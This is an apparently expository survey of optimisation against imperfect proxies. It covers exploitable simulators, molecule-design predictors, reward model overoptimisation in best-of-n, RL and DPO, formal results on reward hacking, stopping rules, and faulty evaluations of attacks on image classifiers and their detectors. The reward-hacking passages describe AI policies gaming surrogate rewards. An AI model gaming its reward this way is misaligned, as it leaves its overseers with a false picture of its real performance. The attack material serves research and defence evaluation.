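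The proof uses small changes to a policy's action probabilities. If J and Ĵ increase fastest in different directions at some policy, some small change raises J and lowers Ĵ, so the policies before and after the change form a reversed pair. If the two directions agree at every policy where both exist, the simulator must rank all the policies correctly. This second claim is harder to prove and relies on J being a ratio of polynomials in the action probabilities. The argument also covers errors in the reward function, for which it recovers an earlier impossibility result.

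The theorem still applies when the search is restricted to the set of all policies within any fixed margin of the best achievable value, or to nearly deterministic policies.

However, a single reversed pair makes a simulator exploitable, even if the two policies differ in value by a billionth. The theorem doesn't estimate how likely a training run is to find such a pair, or how large the loss would be if it did. It also assumes finite numbers of states and actions, so it doesn't cover the Doom simulator, whose frames are lists of continuous numbers. When a designer chooses from a finite list of policies, a simulator can sometimes be imperfect without being exploitable, but the paper gives no general condition that guarantees this.

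A second theorem concerns the size of the reversal. A simulator is ε-exploitable if, for some pair of policies, one policy's true value is more than ε higher than the other's, but its simulated value is more than ε lower. This requires an error of more than ε in the simulated value of at least one of the two policies. An upper limit on such errors therefore rules out large reversals.

The limit depends on how far the simulator's errors can build up. Let rewards lie between 0 and 1 per step, and let δ be the largest total variation distance between the real and simulated distributions of the next state, for any state and action. This distance is the greatest amount by which the two distributions can disagree about the probability of any event. The effective horizon, 1/(1 − γ), is roughly the number of future steps that matter. No reversal larger than ε is possible if this horizon is at most

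H = ½ × [1 + ε + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)]

For example, if δ is 0.01 and the designer tolerates reversals of up to ε = 1, the safe horizon is ½ × (2 + √400), or 11 steps. If δ is 0.0001, it is 101 steps. Planning about ten times further with the same tolerance requires a simulator a hundred times more accurate. The formula is the best possible for the worst case, but a particular simulator may have a much longer safe horizon. The formula is also hard to apply, because δ is the largest error over all states and actions, including ones that no sensible policy would reach.

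Short planning horizons can work well. In *Dream-MPC*, Spieler and Behnke (2026) tested a planner that starts from five candidate action sequences suggested by a trained policy and adjusts each one to raise its predicted return. It performs only the first action of the best sequence, observes the result and plans again. To check for exploitation, they compared predicted and actual returns for a version that looked 15 steps ahead on Acrobot Swingup, a simulated task of swinging up a two-link pendulum. The differences were small over ten test episodes for each of three training runs.

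Spieler and Behnke conclude that the policy may not be exploiting the model. They suggest that the horizon was probably short enough for the predictions to stay accurate, and that replanning at every step may have corrected some errors. This is fairly direct evidence for the one task they tested, since a search that relied on overrated plans would have earned less than predicted, but they caution that the models for other tasks might be less accurate. On Dog Run, which has many more dimensions to control, the existing planner TD-MPC2 overestimated future rewards early in training and underestimated them by the end. Steady exploitation would probably have kept the estimates too high, so other causes were probably involved as well.

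The small differences on Acrobot Swingup are compatible with the theorem. Suppose a model predicts a return of 100 for the chosen policy and 97 for another, but the chosen policy actually earns 98 and the other would have earned 101. Both predictions are within four points of the truth, but the model ranks the policies in the wrong order. It is therefore exploitable by the paper's definition, even though the chosen policy earns only three points less than the other would have.

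### Molecules that only one predictor likes

In drug design, the gold score is a laboratory test, and someone has to make the molecule before it can be tested. Designers therefore often search for molecules that a learned predictor rates as active against a chosen protein. *On failure modes in molecule generation and optimization* (Renz, Van Rompaey and colleagues, 2019) described ways such searches fail unnoticed. One of its experiments checked for exploitation without laboratory work by scoring the molecules with predictors that the search had not used.

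Langevin, Vuilleumier and Bianciotto (2022) repeated the experiment and disputed its interpretation in *Explaining and avoiding failure modes in goal-directed generation of small molecules*. By their account, Renz and colleagues used public data on three proteins, with 842 molecules for EGFR (40 active), 667 for JAK2 (140 active) and 842 for DRD2 (59 active). The team split each dataset into two halves with the same proportion of active molecules and trained three random forests. A random forest is a collection of decision trees, and its score here is the share of trees that predict activity.

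- The optimisation model learned from the first half, and the search maximised its score.
- The model control learned from the same half but started from a different random seed.
- The data control learned from the second half.

Practitioners would normally treat these three predictors as interchangeable. All three should tend to give a truly active molecule a high score. If only the optimisation model gives a molecule a high score, the cause may be a quirk of that forest or of its training data.

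Renz and colleagues ran three kinds of search ten times each. One altered molecular structures by mutation and recombination, another retrained a text-generating network on its own best molecules, and the third moved through a compressed numerical representation of molecules. The optimisation score rose during the searches, while the control scores ended below it on average and sometimes fell. The researchers concluded that the searches exploited biases specific to the optimisation model and its data.

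Langevin and colleagues objected that the three predictors might already disagree about ordinary molecules. To test this, they set aside 10% of each dataset before training any predictor. They then enlarged this held-out set tenfold with close chemical variants, which needed no activity labels because they were only comparing the predictors' scores.

The average difference between the optimisation score and the data control score grew as the optimisation score rose, reaching about 0.3 for the highest-scoring molecules in all three datasets. For EGFR, the highest-scoring held-out molecules had optimisation scores between 0.5 and 0.6 but data control scores below 0.2. Choosing molecules with high scores favours those the predictor happens to overestimate, and a predictor trained on other data does not fully share those overestimates. A search that found more molecules like these would therefore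 produce a large gap without exploiting any new errors in the predictor.

Langevin and colleagues then calculated how low the control scores should be if the searches added no further error. For the molecules at each stage of a search, they drew control scores at random from held-out molecules with similar optimisation scores. They used these draws to construct a tolerance interval, a range expected to contain 95% of the control scores. The control scores in the searches did not fall below this range.

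The original disagreement could therefore account for the gap, but exploitation remains possible, as Langevin and colleagues accept in their results. Their discussion, however, attributes the gap to the initial disagreement instead of exploitation, which is more than the check can establish. The interval describes the spread of scores for individual molecules, but they plotted control scores averaged over whole runs against it. If ordinary molecules had control scores from 0 to 0.5 with an average of 0.2, a run whose average had dropped to 0.05 would still pass. The check also provides no basis for judging optimisation scores higher than any in the held-out set, and that set was small. For EGFR it contained about 84 molecules before the enlargement, of which only about four would have been active. Close variants of the same molecules add little independent information.

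Langevin and colleagues also ran the three kinds of search on two tasks in which the predictors largely agreed from the start. The first task used a protein called ALDH1, and they split the data by pairing similar molecules and placing one of each pair in each half. The second task used JAK2 again, but with forests of 200 trees instead of 100 and at least three training molecules in each final branch instead of one, which made the forests less likely to fit chance patterns. The large gap between the optimisation and control scores disappeared in both tasks.

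This is good evidence that much of the original gap came from the predictors, but Langevin and colleagues also changed where the searches began. Renz and colleagues had started from a random subset of ChEMBL, a large public database of molecules, while Langevin and colleagues started from the held-out molecules, which resemble the training data. They argue that the original choice introduced a distribution shift. Starting closer to the training data may also have kept the searches away from regions where the predictors fail, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of better agreement from that of the closer starting point.

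Agreement between predictors can also be misleading, because they may share the same mistakes. This is likely for the ALDH1 predictors when similar molecules are paired across the two halves, which makes their training data nearly the same. In both tasks, the text-generating search produced structures unlike usable drugs even though the control scores tracked the optimisation score. Some of the ALDH1 molecules contained repeated tetrazole rings and long chains with sulphur–sulphur bonds. Langevin and colleagues treat poor chemistry as largely separate from the score gap, since the predictors estimate only activity and a molecule could be active but useless as a drug. A later review, *Generative Deep Learning for de Novo Drug Design*, still lists exploiting biases in the scoring function among the risks of these searches.

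Neither experiment measured whether the generated molecules were active, so the dispute is about how one prediction compares with another. Chemists could help resolve it by testing three groups in the laboratory: the optimised molecules, ordinary molecules with equally high optimisation scores, and equally unusual molecules chosen without the predictor. If the predictor overrated the optimised molecules clearly more than both other groups, that would be evidence of exploitation. However, many of the optimised molecules might be impossible to make, and leaving them out would bias the comparison towards the more realistic ones.

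## When further optimisation lowers the true reward

A search can exploit a predictor's errors and still leave the designer better off. Optimised molecules, for example, could be less active than predicted but more active than the ones the search began with. To decide when to stop, the designer needs to know whether the true reward is still rising. Let d be the optimisation pressure, S(d) the policy's average surrogate reward at that pressure, and R(d) its average true reward. While S(d) rises, there are three possible outcomes for R(d):

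- It rises more slowly than S(d). More optimisation still helps, but by less than the scores suggest. Best-of-n selection with independent normal errors behaves this way.
- It levels off, and more optimisation achieves nothing.
- It falls, and more optimisation does harm. Only this outcome is overoptimisation.

We need a common scale to compare the slopes of S(d) and R(d), but not to tell whether R(d) is falling. The true reward can fall and still be well above its starting level, so an overoptimised policy may be better than the original.

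### An experiment with a known true reward

People cannot cheaply supply enough gold scores to find the point where R(d) starts to fall. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, OpenAI researchers therefore used a 6-billion-parameter reward model in place of human judges. They used this gold model to label 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the higher-scoring one as preferred. They held out a tenth of the pairs for testing and used the rest to train surrogate reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter language model against each surrogate and scored its answers with the gold model.

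Under both best-of-n and reinforcement learning, the average gold score rose and then fell while the surrogate score kept rising. With d defined as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, two formulas fitted the gold scores well:

best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β ln d)

Here α and β are coefficients fitted to each series of results, and this β is not the weight of a KL penalty. Roughly, α describes the early gains and β the later decline. The reinforcement learning formula cannot hold very close to d = 0, where its slope would be infinite.

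For best-of-n, the divergence depends only on n. Let u be the share of possible answers that score below a given answer. For a single random draw, u is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. For the winner of n draws, its probability density is nu^(n−1), because the other n − 1 draws must all score lower. The divergence is the winner's average value of ln[nu^(n−1)]. Since the average of ln u for the winner is −1/n, this gives

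KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n

The divergence is therefore 1.4 nats for 10 candidates, 5.9 for 1,000 and 10.0 for 60,000.

The gold score peaks where the slope of its curve is zero. For best-of-n, the slope is α − 2βd, so the peak is at d = α/(2β), with height α²/(4β). (A caption in the paper mistakenly gives the position, α/(2β), as the height.) For reinforcement learning, the slope is α − β − β ln d, so the peak is at d = e^(α/β − 1), with height βd. If the formulas continue to hold, the gold score returns to its starting level at four times the peak's KL divergence for best-of-n and about 7.4 times for reinforcement learning.

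Suppose α is 1 and β is 0.2. The true reward under best-of-n then peaks at 6.25 nats, or about 1,400 candidates. The gains would disappear entirely only at 25 nats, or about 200 billion candidates. With these coefficients, a designer who draws too many candidates will lose some of the improvement but is unlikely to end up below the starting point.

The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using data for up to 1,000 candidates. It still predicted the gold scores accurately when they tested it on up to 60,000, which is stronger evidence than a good fit to the data used to choose it. They found no satisfactory formula for the surrogate scores.

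The curves average over many prompts, and single prompts can behave quite differently. One prompt was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Of ten answers, the one with the highest surrogate score was "A sponge", with a surrogate score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. The best of 100 by surrogate score was about a tornado, with a surrogate score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34. The best of 30,000 described a pothole and had the highest gold score, 0.55. A person would presumably choose the sponge, but here the gold model's score is the true reward by definition.

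### What moves the peak

Larger reward models produced higher gold scores and less overoptimisation. For reinforcement learning, the same value of α fitted reward models of every size, and β fell smoothly as size increased. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* attributes β mostly to extremal failures, in which the policy's outputs move outside the reward model's training data. If so, the decline in β with size would mean that larger reward models remain accurate further from their training data. This interpretation is plausible, but the experiment did not test it separately.

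More comparisons also helped once there were at least about 2,000. With fewer, reward models of every size predicted preferences little better than chance. Training repeatedly on the same comparisons did not make up for having too few. One pass over 2,000 comparisons gave an average test loss of 0.686, compared with 0.693 for guessing. Four passes over the same comparisons gave 0.684, while one pass over 8,000 different comparisons gave 0.655.

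Policy size had less effect. The 6-billion-parameter policy started from a higher gold score than the 1.2-billion-parameter policy and gained less from optimisation, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence. The gap between surrogate and gold scores was also nearly the same. This part of the study compared only two policy sizes, so it is weak evidence about much larger ones.

The researchers also varied the strength of the KL penalty. At a given divergence, a stronger penalty raised the policy's surrogate score but did not measurably improve its gold score. The penalty only made training settle at a smaller divergence, much as stopping early would. It can still prevent overoptimisation by keeping the divergence below the point where the gold score peaks, but in this experiment it did not raise that peak. The researchers warn that the result may depend heavily on training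 settings, and they used only one policy size and one reward model size.

KL divergence is also a poor way to compare methods. Reinforcement learning moved much further from the starting policy than best-of-n did for the same improvement. Plotting the gold score against the surrogate score made the methods look more alike, with reinforcement learning reaching a higher peak gold score. A KL limit of 10 nats that suits best-of-n may therefore be far too strict for reinforcement learning.

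### Training without a separate reward model

Some training methods have no separate reward model to exploit. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), the best known of them, uses a property of the KL penalty. If λ is the weight of the penalty and r(y) the reward for answer y, the policy that best balances reward against divergence gives each answer a probability proportional to π₀(y) × e^(r(y)/λ). Rearranging this gives

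r(y) = λ ln[π(y)/π₀(y)] + a constant

The constant is the same for every answer to a given prompt, so DPO uses the policy's own implicit reward model and trains the policy directly to raise this log ratio for answers people preferred, relative to the ones they rejected.

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) tested DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, on summarising Reddit posts. They trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters at seven penalty weights. In place of a gold score, they measured how often GPT-4, an OpenAI model, judged a model's summary better than the one in the dataset.

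For all three methods, the win rate rose and then fell as the permitted divergence increased. Models allowed to diverge more did best after about a quarter of one pass through the data and then got worse. The 1-billion-parameter model deteriorated almost immediately, while the 6.9-billion-parameter model trained with IPO showed little or no decline. Training without a separate reward model therefore does not prevent the problem, although the method and model size affect its severity.

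The OpenAI formula for reinforcement learning fitted these win rates with half the error of a quadratic in KL divergence. A quadratic in d fitted about as well as the formula, so the experiment supports a rise followed by a fall but does not settle the curve's exact shape. In most cases, the implicit reward model's accuracy at classifying preferences was a poor predictor of the win rate, so a designer could not have relied on it to decide when to stop optimising.

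Rafailov and colleagues attribute the decline to the fact that any preference dataset covers only a small share of possible answers. Suppose there are three possible answers, and the data contain two judgements, one preferring the first answer to the second and one preferring the second to the first. DPO's training loss is then lowest whenever the policy gives those two answers equal probability. The policy can do this by splitting all the probability between them, or by giving each almost none and nearly always producing the third answer, which nobody has judged. In a small simulation with a single preference between two sequences, all three methods gave substantial probability to sequences that were absent from the data.

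### How much optimisation the data can support

The OpenAI study found that more comparisons allow more optimisation, but it gave no formula for how much. In September 2026, three MIT researchers proposed one in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. If M is the number of comparisons and K is the permitted KL divergence, the largest achievable gain in true reward grows roughly as the square root of the smaller of ln M and K.

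Their theory treats each possible answer as having an independent, normally distributed true reward with standard deviation σ. Each prompt makes a random share p of all answers relevant. The policy sees the results of M comparisons, made without knowing which prompt will come, and then chooses among the relevant answers. For any such policy, they prove that

average gain ≤ σ √(2 × min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)})

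One half of the proof limits what a policy can gain from a given divergence. The starting policy knows nothing about the rewards, so its choices have normally distributed rewards. A standard inequality limits how far an average can rise when a distribution moves by K nats. For any positive t, it gives

average gain ≤ K/t + tσ²/2

The right-hand side is smallest when t = √(2K)/σ, and it then equals σ√(2K).

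The other half limits what can be learned from the data. M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers, and in this model they contain no information about any other answer. On average, at most 2pM of the compared answers are relevant to the prompt. Even a policy with access to all their true rewards could do no better than pick the best one. The highest of N normal draws exceeds their mean by at most σ√(2 ln N) on average. A slightly more careful version of this step gives ln(1 + 2pM).

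The researchers also describe a method that picks about √(2M) answers and compares every pair, which reveals their full order. When the budgets are large, its gain is close to σ√(2 × min{K, ln(p√(2M))}), within a factor of about √2 of the upper bound. The gain grows at the same rate when the labels are noisy.

The data enter through a logarithm, so each additional comparison is worth less than the last. When pM is large, doubling M raises the upper bound on useful divergence by ln 2, or about 0.69 nats. In the pairwise method, the increase is only half as large. If p is 0.01, for example, the upper bound is 8.7 nats with 300,000 comparisons and 9.4 with 600,000. The maximum gain rises by about 4%, from 4.17σ to 4.33σ. In best-of-n, doubling n adds about 0.69 nats of divergence, so a team that doubles its data can justify at most doubling its candidates.

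This result predicts a ceiling on the true reward but does not by itself predict a fall, because a policy with a larger divergence budget does not have to use it. In the pairwise construction, the surrogate is the expected true reward given the comparisons, calculated by Bayes' rule. Its average therefore equals the average true reward for every policy in the model, so raising one raises the other. Further optimisation lowers the true reward only if the surrogate has errors that Bayes' rule would have corrected, as fitted reward models usually do.

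To test the formula, the MIT team used a reward model with 70 billion parameters as the gold standard and trained surrogates with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. They generated 600 answers to each of 1,000 prompts and arranged them into 300,000 pairs. They trained ten versions of each surrogate on different amounts of this data, from 600 comparisons to all 300,000. They then selected the best of up to 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts and recorded the highest average gain for each version.

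For the smallest surrogate, a straight line in √(ln M) explained 99.2% of the variation in that gain, compared with 80.3% for a line in √M and 57.1% for a line in M, so returns to data clearly diminish. The evidence for taking the square root of ln M is less clear, because a line in ln M explained 99.0%. Between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, ln M only doubles, from 6.4 to 12.6, and over that range √(ln M) is almost a straight line in ln M. With noiseless labels, √(ln M) did fit better for the two larger surrogates, by a statistically significant margin. When the team added noise that changed about a third of the labels, the fit weakened to between 94.7% and 96.3%, and ln M fitted slightly better for the smallest surrogate.

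The theory also doesn't describe how these surrogates work, because it assumes that comparisons give no information about an answer that no one has compared. In the experiment, every test answer was new, so all the gains came from generalising to unseen text. The researchers use p as a rough measure of this generalisation but do not estimate it. Without an estimate of p, the formula gives how quickly the useful divergence grows with data but not where it starts, so a designer still needs gold scores to find the ceiling.

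### Could a better proxy avoid the fall?

A proxy that never ranks a worse policy above a better one cannot cause overoptimisation. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, investigated when such a proxy exists. They call a proxy and a true reward hackable if the two rank some pair of policies in opposite orders, and unhackable otherwise. The rewards from an exploitable simulator and from the real environment are hackable in this sense.

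Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to its owner. A proxy that gives 1 each for the attic and bedroom and nothing for the kitchen is unhackable, because it sometimes scores two outcomes equally when the owner prefers one, but never scores the worse outcome higher. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it scores cleaning the attic alone above cleaning the other two rooms, which the owner values twice as much.

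For richer sets of policies, they prove that almost every proxy is hackable. The argument has four premises:

1. A policy's average reward is a weighted sum of how often it takes each action in each state, with the rewards as the weights.
2. The set of policies contains at least one policy together with every policy sufficiently close to it.
3. Neither reward is trivial, meaning that each gives different averages to at least some of the policies.
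4. The proxy and the true reward do not rank the policies in exactly the same order, ties included.

The conclusion is that at least one pair of policies is reversed.

To see why, we can treat the action frequencies as coordinates, so that each policy is a point in space. The first premise then gives each reward a fixed direction in which its average rises fastest. We represent these directions by arrows of length 1, t for the true reward and p for the proxy. There must be an angle θ between the arrows, because the two rewards would otherwise rank all policies identically, which the fourth premise rules out. Moving the policy in the direction p − t raises the proxy reward in proportion to 1 − cos θ and lowers the true reward in proportion to the same quantity. The second premise guarantees that a small enough step in this direction leads to another policy in the set.

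The first premise holds for most reinforcement learning, but not when the designer cares more about the worst outcome than the average. The third excludes only rewards that leave nothing to optimise. The fourth holds for practically any learned surrogate, since a fitted model is unlikely to agree with the true reward on every ranking.

The second premise is the most restrictive. The robot above has only eight policies, one for each set of rooms. If it can also choose rooms at random, the two-room proxy becomes hackable. If it cleans the attic half the time and no other room, it earns 0.5 by both measures. If it always cleans the kitchen and cleans the attic 40% of the time, it earns only 0.4 from the proxy but is worth 1.4 to the owner.

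For finite sets of policies, Skalse and colleagues state a theorem that a non-trivial unhackable proxy with a different ranking always exists. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* corrects it by adding the condition that the policies do not all lie on one line in the space of action frequencies. If they do, any non-trivial reward either rises or falls along the line, so two such rewards rank the policies identically or in exactly opposite orders. The corrected theorem guarantees that an unhackable proxy exists, but it does not help a designer find one or check whether a particular surrogate qualifies.

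### Existence and likelihood

The theorem's second premise fails for a neural network, which cannot represent every policy close to its current one because it has far fewer parameters than there are combinations of text and next word. But the same reasoning applies to the network's parameters, because small changes to them can also raise one reward and lower the other. A KL limit does not avoid the theorem, because the policies within the limit normally include a small neighbourhood of the starting policy.

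The more serious objection, which also applies to exploitable simulators, is that an optimiser may be unlikely to move from the better policy of a reversed pair to the worse one. Suppose the angle between the two arrows is 10 degrees. Moving along the proxy's arrow raises the true reward at 98.5% of the fastest possible rate. The reversing direction p − t is almost at right angles to the proxy's arrow, and raises the proxy only 8.7% as fast as moving along that arrow does. An optimiser that follows the steepest path would not take the reversing direction while the direct path is open.

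Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is conservative, and suggest studying when hackable proxies are approximately safe, or safe under limited optimisation. They defend the strict definition by arguing that the course of reinforcement learning is hard to predict. They cite experiments in which the true reward improved for some time and then collapsed suddenly as the policy's behaviour changed, and a study by Pan and colleagues in which optimising hand-made proxies led to reward hacking in five of nine settings. Other settings may therefore not show smooth curves like those in the OpenAI study.

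### Where the path turns

Karwowski and colleagues use the same space of action frequencies to explain why an optimiser that starts by improving the true reward may later reduce it. The possible frequencies fill a region with flat sides and corners, because no probability can be negative. Each corner is a policy that makes no random choices. In the interior, an optimiser can move along the proxy's arrow, and the true reward rises too if the angle between that arrow and the true reward's arrow is below 90 degrees. When the optimiser reaches a side, it has to follow the boundary in a direction that still raises the proxy, and that direction may lower the true reward.

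A choice among three answers shows the effect. Let answer A have a surrogate reward of 0 and a true reward of 0, B have 0.9 and 1, and C have 1 and 0.5. The policy starts with equal probabilities and follows the steepest path for the surrogate:

| Stage | Probability of A | Probability of B | Probability of C | Surrogate reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.63 | 0.50 |
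| A eliminated | 0 | 0.47 | 0.53 | 0.95 | 0.74 |
| End | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.50 |

At first the policy moves probability away from A, which scores badly on both rewards, and the true reward rises. Once A is gone, the surrogate can rise only if probability moves from B to C. This lowers the true reward, because the surrogate ranks B and C in the wrong order. The surrogate's errors are the same throughout, but they start to do harm only when no remaining change would raise both rewards.

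This differs from the extremal account of the OpenAI curves, in which the surrogate's predictions get worse as the outputs become less like its training data. Both mechanisms can operate at once, and a rise and then a fall in the true reward isn't enough to tell which one caused it.

To estimate how often the true reward falls, Karwowski and colleagues simulated grid worlds, decision trees and randomly generated environments. In each, they made proxies by blending the true reward with another randomly drawn reward in varying proportions. The true reward declined in 19.3% of 30,400 cases, counting drops of any size. This share also depends on how they mixed the rewards, since proxies closer to the true reward caused fewer declines. It therefore does not estimate the risk in a real training run.

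The geometry also leads to a rule for when to stop. Suppose the designer knows that the angle between the true reward and the proxy is at most θ. The next step is safe for every such true reward as long as

(gain in proxy reward) / (distance moved) ≥ sin θ × (fastest possible rate of gain)

Distance here means the straight-line distance between the two sets of action frequencies. If a step makes an angle ψ with the proxy's arrow, the proxy gains at cos ψ times the fastest possible rate. In the worst case, the true reward's arrow points a further θ away, and the true reward falls if ψ + θ exceeds 90 degrees, or equivalently if cos ψ is less than sin θ. On the steepest path, the proxy's rate of gain never increases, so a designer who stops at the first unsafe step gets the best worst-case result on that path.

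In the three-answer example, the angle is about 35 degrees and the minimum safe rate is 0.45. The surrogate gains 0.78 per unit of distance until the policy no longer chooses A, and 0.07 after that. The rule therefore stops the policy at the peak, where the true reward is 0.74. It would stop at the same point if C's true reward were 1.1, although continuing would then raise the policy's true reward from 1.05 to 1.10. The rule stops when any true reward within the angle could fall, so it also stops in many cases where the actual one would have kept rising.

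In the simulations the rule prevented every decline, but on average it gave up between 10% and 44% of the reward, depending on the size and type of environment. The loss was smaller when the proxy was close to the true reward. Accepting this loss makes sense when a decline would be dangerous, as Karwowski and colleagues recommend, but a designer who could tolerate a small decline would often do better to continue optimising.

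The rule would be difficult to apply to a large model. It requires estimates of how often the policy takes each action in each state, which are noisy and take a lot of computation in large environments. It also requires a reliable upper limit on θ, and comparing surrogate and gold scores on ordinary outputs may give a limit that is too low. The rule's guarantee would then no longer hold, and the true reward might fall as far as it would have without the rule.

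## Attack searches guided by a stand-in loss or a stand-in model

The true objective of an attack on an image classifier is to fool it. Running the classifier once is enough to check whether an attempt succeeded, but a yes or no gives a search little guidance, so attack searches follow a stand-in. A stand-in loss is a smooth score computed on the real target, such as the probability that the classifier gives to the correct label. A stand-in model, or substitute, is a different model that the search attacks because the attacker can't access the target or because the target gives no usable gradient. An attack on a substitute also needs a loss, so many attacks use both.

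When a final check on the real target is easy to run, a bad stand-in makes the target look safer than it is, because the search misses attacks that would have worked. It doesn't add false successes, since the check confirms each success on the real target. A judge's false positives make the target look less safe than it is.

### Consistent losses

An adversarial example is an input with a small change that makes a classifier get it wrong. Let x be an image, y its correct label and δ the change. The search tries to

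minimise L(x + δ, y) over all changes δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

where ε limits the size of the change and L is the stand-in loss. The loss is consistent if a decrease in it guarantees a higher success rate. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, apply this test to published attacks, although they maximise the loss, so their signs are reversed. They separate inconsistency from the more familiar problem of a loss that is hard to optimise. A better search method may overcome the latter, but with an inconsistent loss an attack may fail even if the optimiser is certain to find the best possible value.

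Even a standard loss can be inconsistent. Suppose a classifier has three labels and only two changes are small enough to be allowed:

| Change | Correct label | Second label | Third label | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.30 | Attack fails |
| B | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.00 | Attack succeeds |

A search that minimises the probability of the correct label, or equivalently maximises the usual cross-entropy loss, will choose A and fail. The margin is the probability of the correct label minus the highest probability of any other label. It is 0.10 for A and −0.10 for B. An attack succeeds exactly when the margin is negative, so a search that minimises the margin will choose B and succeed.

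Lowering an image's margin never turns a success into a failure, but it may not change the outcome, as when the margin falls from 0.3 to 0.2. Over several images, a lower average margin can even come with fewer successes. Two images with margins of −0.1 each have an average of −0.1, and both are successes. Margins of −0.9 and 0.3 have a lower average, −0.3, but only the first image is a success.

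Many defences add a detector that rejects suspicious inputs. An attack must then fool the classifier and get past the detector, so a margin computed on the classifier alone is no longer consistent. If the detector also has a margin that is negative when it accepts the input, the larger of the two margins is consistent, because it is negative only when both are.

Tramèr and colleagues re-examined thirteen defences that had appeared at three major machine learning conferences, and found attacks that reduced the accuracy of every one substantially below what had been claimed. Nearly all of the original evaluations had already tried attacks designed for the defence in question. An inconsistent loss was one theme in five cases. The team chose the defences for variety, so five in thirteen is not an estimate of how common the problem is. The findings are well supported, because the developers of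 twelve defences accepted that the attacks worked and the developers of the other did not reply.

Learning theorists use "consistent" for a related property of the losses used to train classifiers. *Adversarial Consistency and the Uniqueness of the Adversarial Bayes Classifier* (2024) calls a loss adversarially consistent if driving its worst-case value under attack to its minimum always drives the error rate under attack to its minimum too. Most convex losses have the equivalent property without an attack, but an earlier result cited in the paper shows that no convex loss is adversarially consistent for every data distribution. The paper proves that, under reasonable assumptions, a convex loss is adversarially consistent for a particular distribution exactly when only one classifier achieves the lowest possible error under attack. Unlike Tramèr's test, which concerns the attacker's choice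 of input, this property concerns the defender's choice of classifier.

### Six ways for an attack to fail

When an attack finds nothing, the defence may be strong or the attack may be faulty. Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021), in *Indicators of Attack Failure*, list six faults in gradient-based attacks, which follow the slope of the loss, and propose an automatic indicator for each:

| Fault | The indicator fires when |
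|---|---|
| The model provides no usable slope | The slope is zero or computing it causes an error |
| The slope is mostly noise | Tiny random changes to the input alter the loss by at least 10% on average |
| The program discards a success | The final attempt fails but an earlier one in the same search succeeded |
| The search stops too early | The last ten steps account for at least 1% of the total improvement in the loss |
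| The attack does not carry over from a substitute | The attempt fools the substitute but not the target |
| The search gets stuck | The attack fails even with no limit on the size of the change |

The discarded successes come from a programming error. Many attack programs returned the last attempt in a search instead of the best one, even when the last attempt failed and an earlier one had worked. Pintor and colleagues found this error in how the four most widely used software libraries implemented a standard attack. The programs could have avoided it by checking the true objective at every step, which takes little computation for an image classifier.

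The team applied the indicators to seven defences, most of which other researchers had already shown to be weaker than claimed. It measured robust accuracy, the share of images that the classifier still labels correctly under attack, on 100 test images for each defence. It then repaired the faults and ran the attacks again:

| Defence | Robust accuracy in the original evaluation | After repair |
|---|---|---|
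| Defensive distillation | 95% | 1% |
| k-Winners Take All | 67% | 9% |
| Random input transformations | 32% | 0% |
| Ensemble diversity | 48% | 0% |
| Turning a weakness into a strength (one of its detectors) | 77% | 1% |
| JPEG compression | 74% | 1% |
| Deep neural rejection | 75% | 3% |

The small samples cannot explain drops this large, but not all of the drops came from a bad stand-in. For ensemble diversity, the team changed only the number of search steps, from 10 to 100. For k-Winners Take All, it corrected a noisy slope, the discarded successes and an early stop together, so the results do not show how much each fault contributed.

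Pintor and colleagues also ran an automated attack with two different losses, which comes closer to isolating the effect of the stand-in. One loss was cross-entropy, and the other used differences between the classifier's raw scores. Against defensive distillation, robust accuracy was 99% under the cross-entropy attack and 0% under the raw-score attack. Against the "weakness into a strength" detector, it was 3% with cross-entropy and 68% with raw scores. An evaluator who tried only one loss would have judged one of these defences strong. Distillation makes the classifier so confident that the cross-entropy loss becomes almost flat, which is an optimisation problem. Against the detector, the raw-score attack could not avoid rejection, which looks more like an inconsistent loss, although the indicator for a stuck search also fired.

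Pintor and colleagues included two models as examples of sound evaluations, one undefended and one with 48% robust accuracy, and no indicators fired for either. Two models are too few to estimate how often the indicators raise false alarms. Pintor and colleagues also warn that a model isn't proven robust just because no indicator fires, since the indicators cover only known faults.

They then tested six more recent defences, with estimated robust accuracies between 47% and 90%. The indicator for a stuck search fired for all six, and they conclude that the estimates are unreliable. The indicator does show that the attack has a fault, because an attacker who can change an image without limit can always turn it into a picture of something else. However, it fires if the unlimited attack fails on even one of ten images. It also does not show whether a better attack would succeed within the normal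 limit, so the true robust accuracies could be much lower than the estimates or almost the same.

### Attacks that fool only the substitute

The JPEG defence compresses each image before classifying it. Compression has no usable gradient, so the original evaluation attacked the same classifier without the compression step, then tested the resulting images on the full defence. This substitute was nearly identical to the target, yet the fifth indicator fired for 78% of samples. The evaluation estimated robust accuracy at 74%.

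Part of the problem was the original attack, which Pintor and colleagues say carried over badly because it didn't aim for high confidence in the wrong label. When they ran their automated attack on the same substitute, robust accuracy fell to 51% with cross-entropy and 70% with raw scores. When they approximated the slope of the complete defence and also aimed for high confidence, it fell to 1%. (Their text gives 0.01%, apparently a mistake for the 0.01 in their results.) Leaving out the compression step therefore seems to have caused most of the overestimate, although the last attack also changed the loss.

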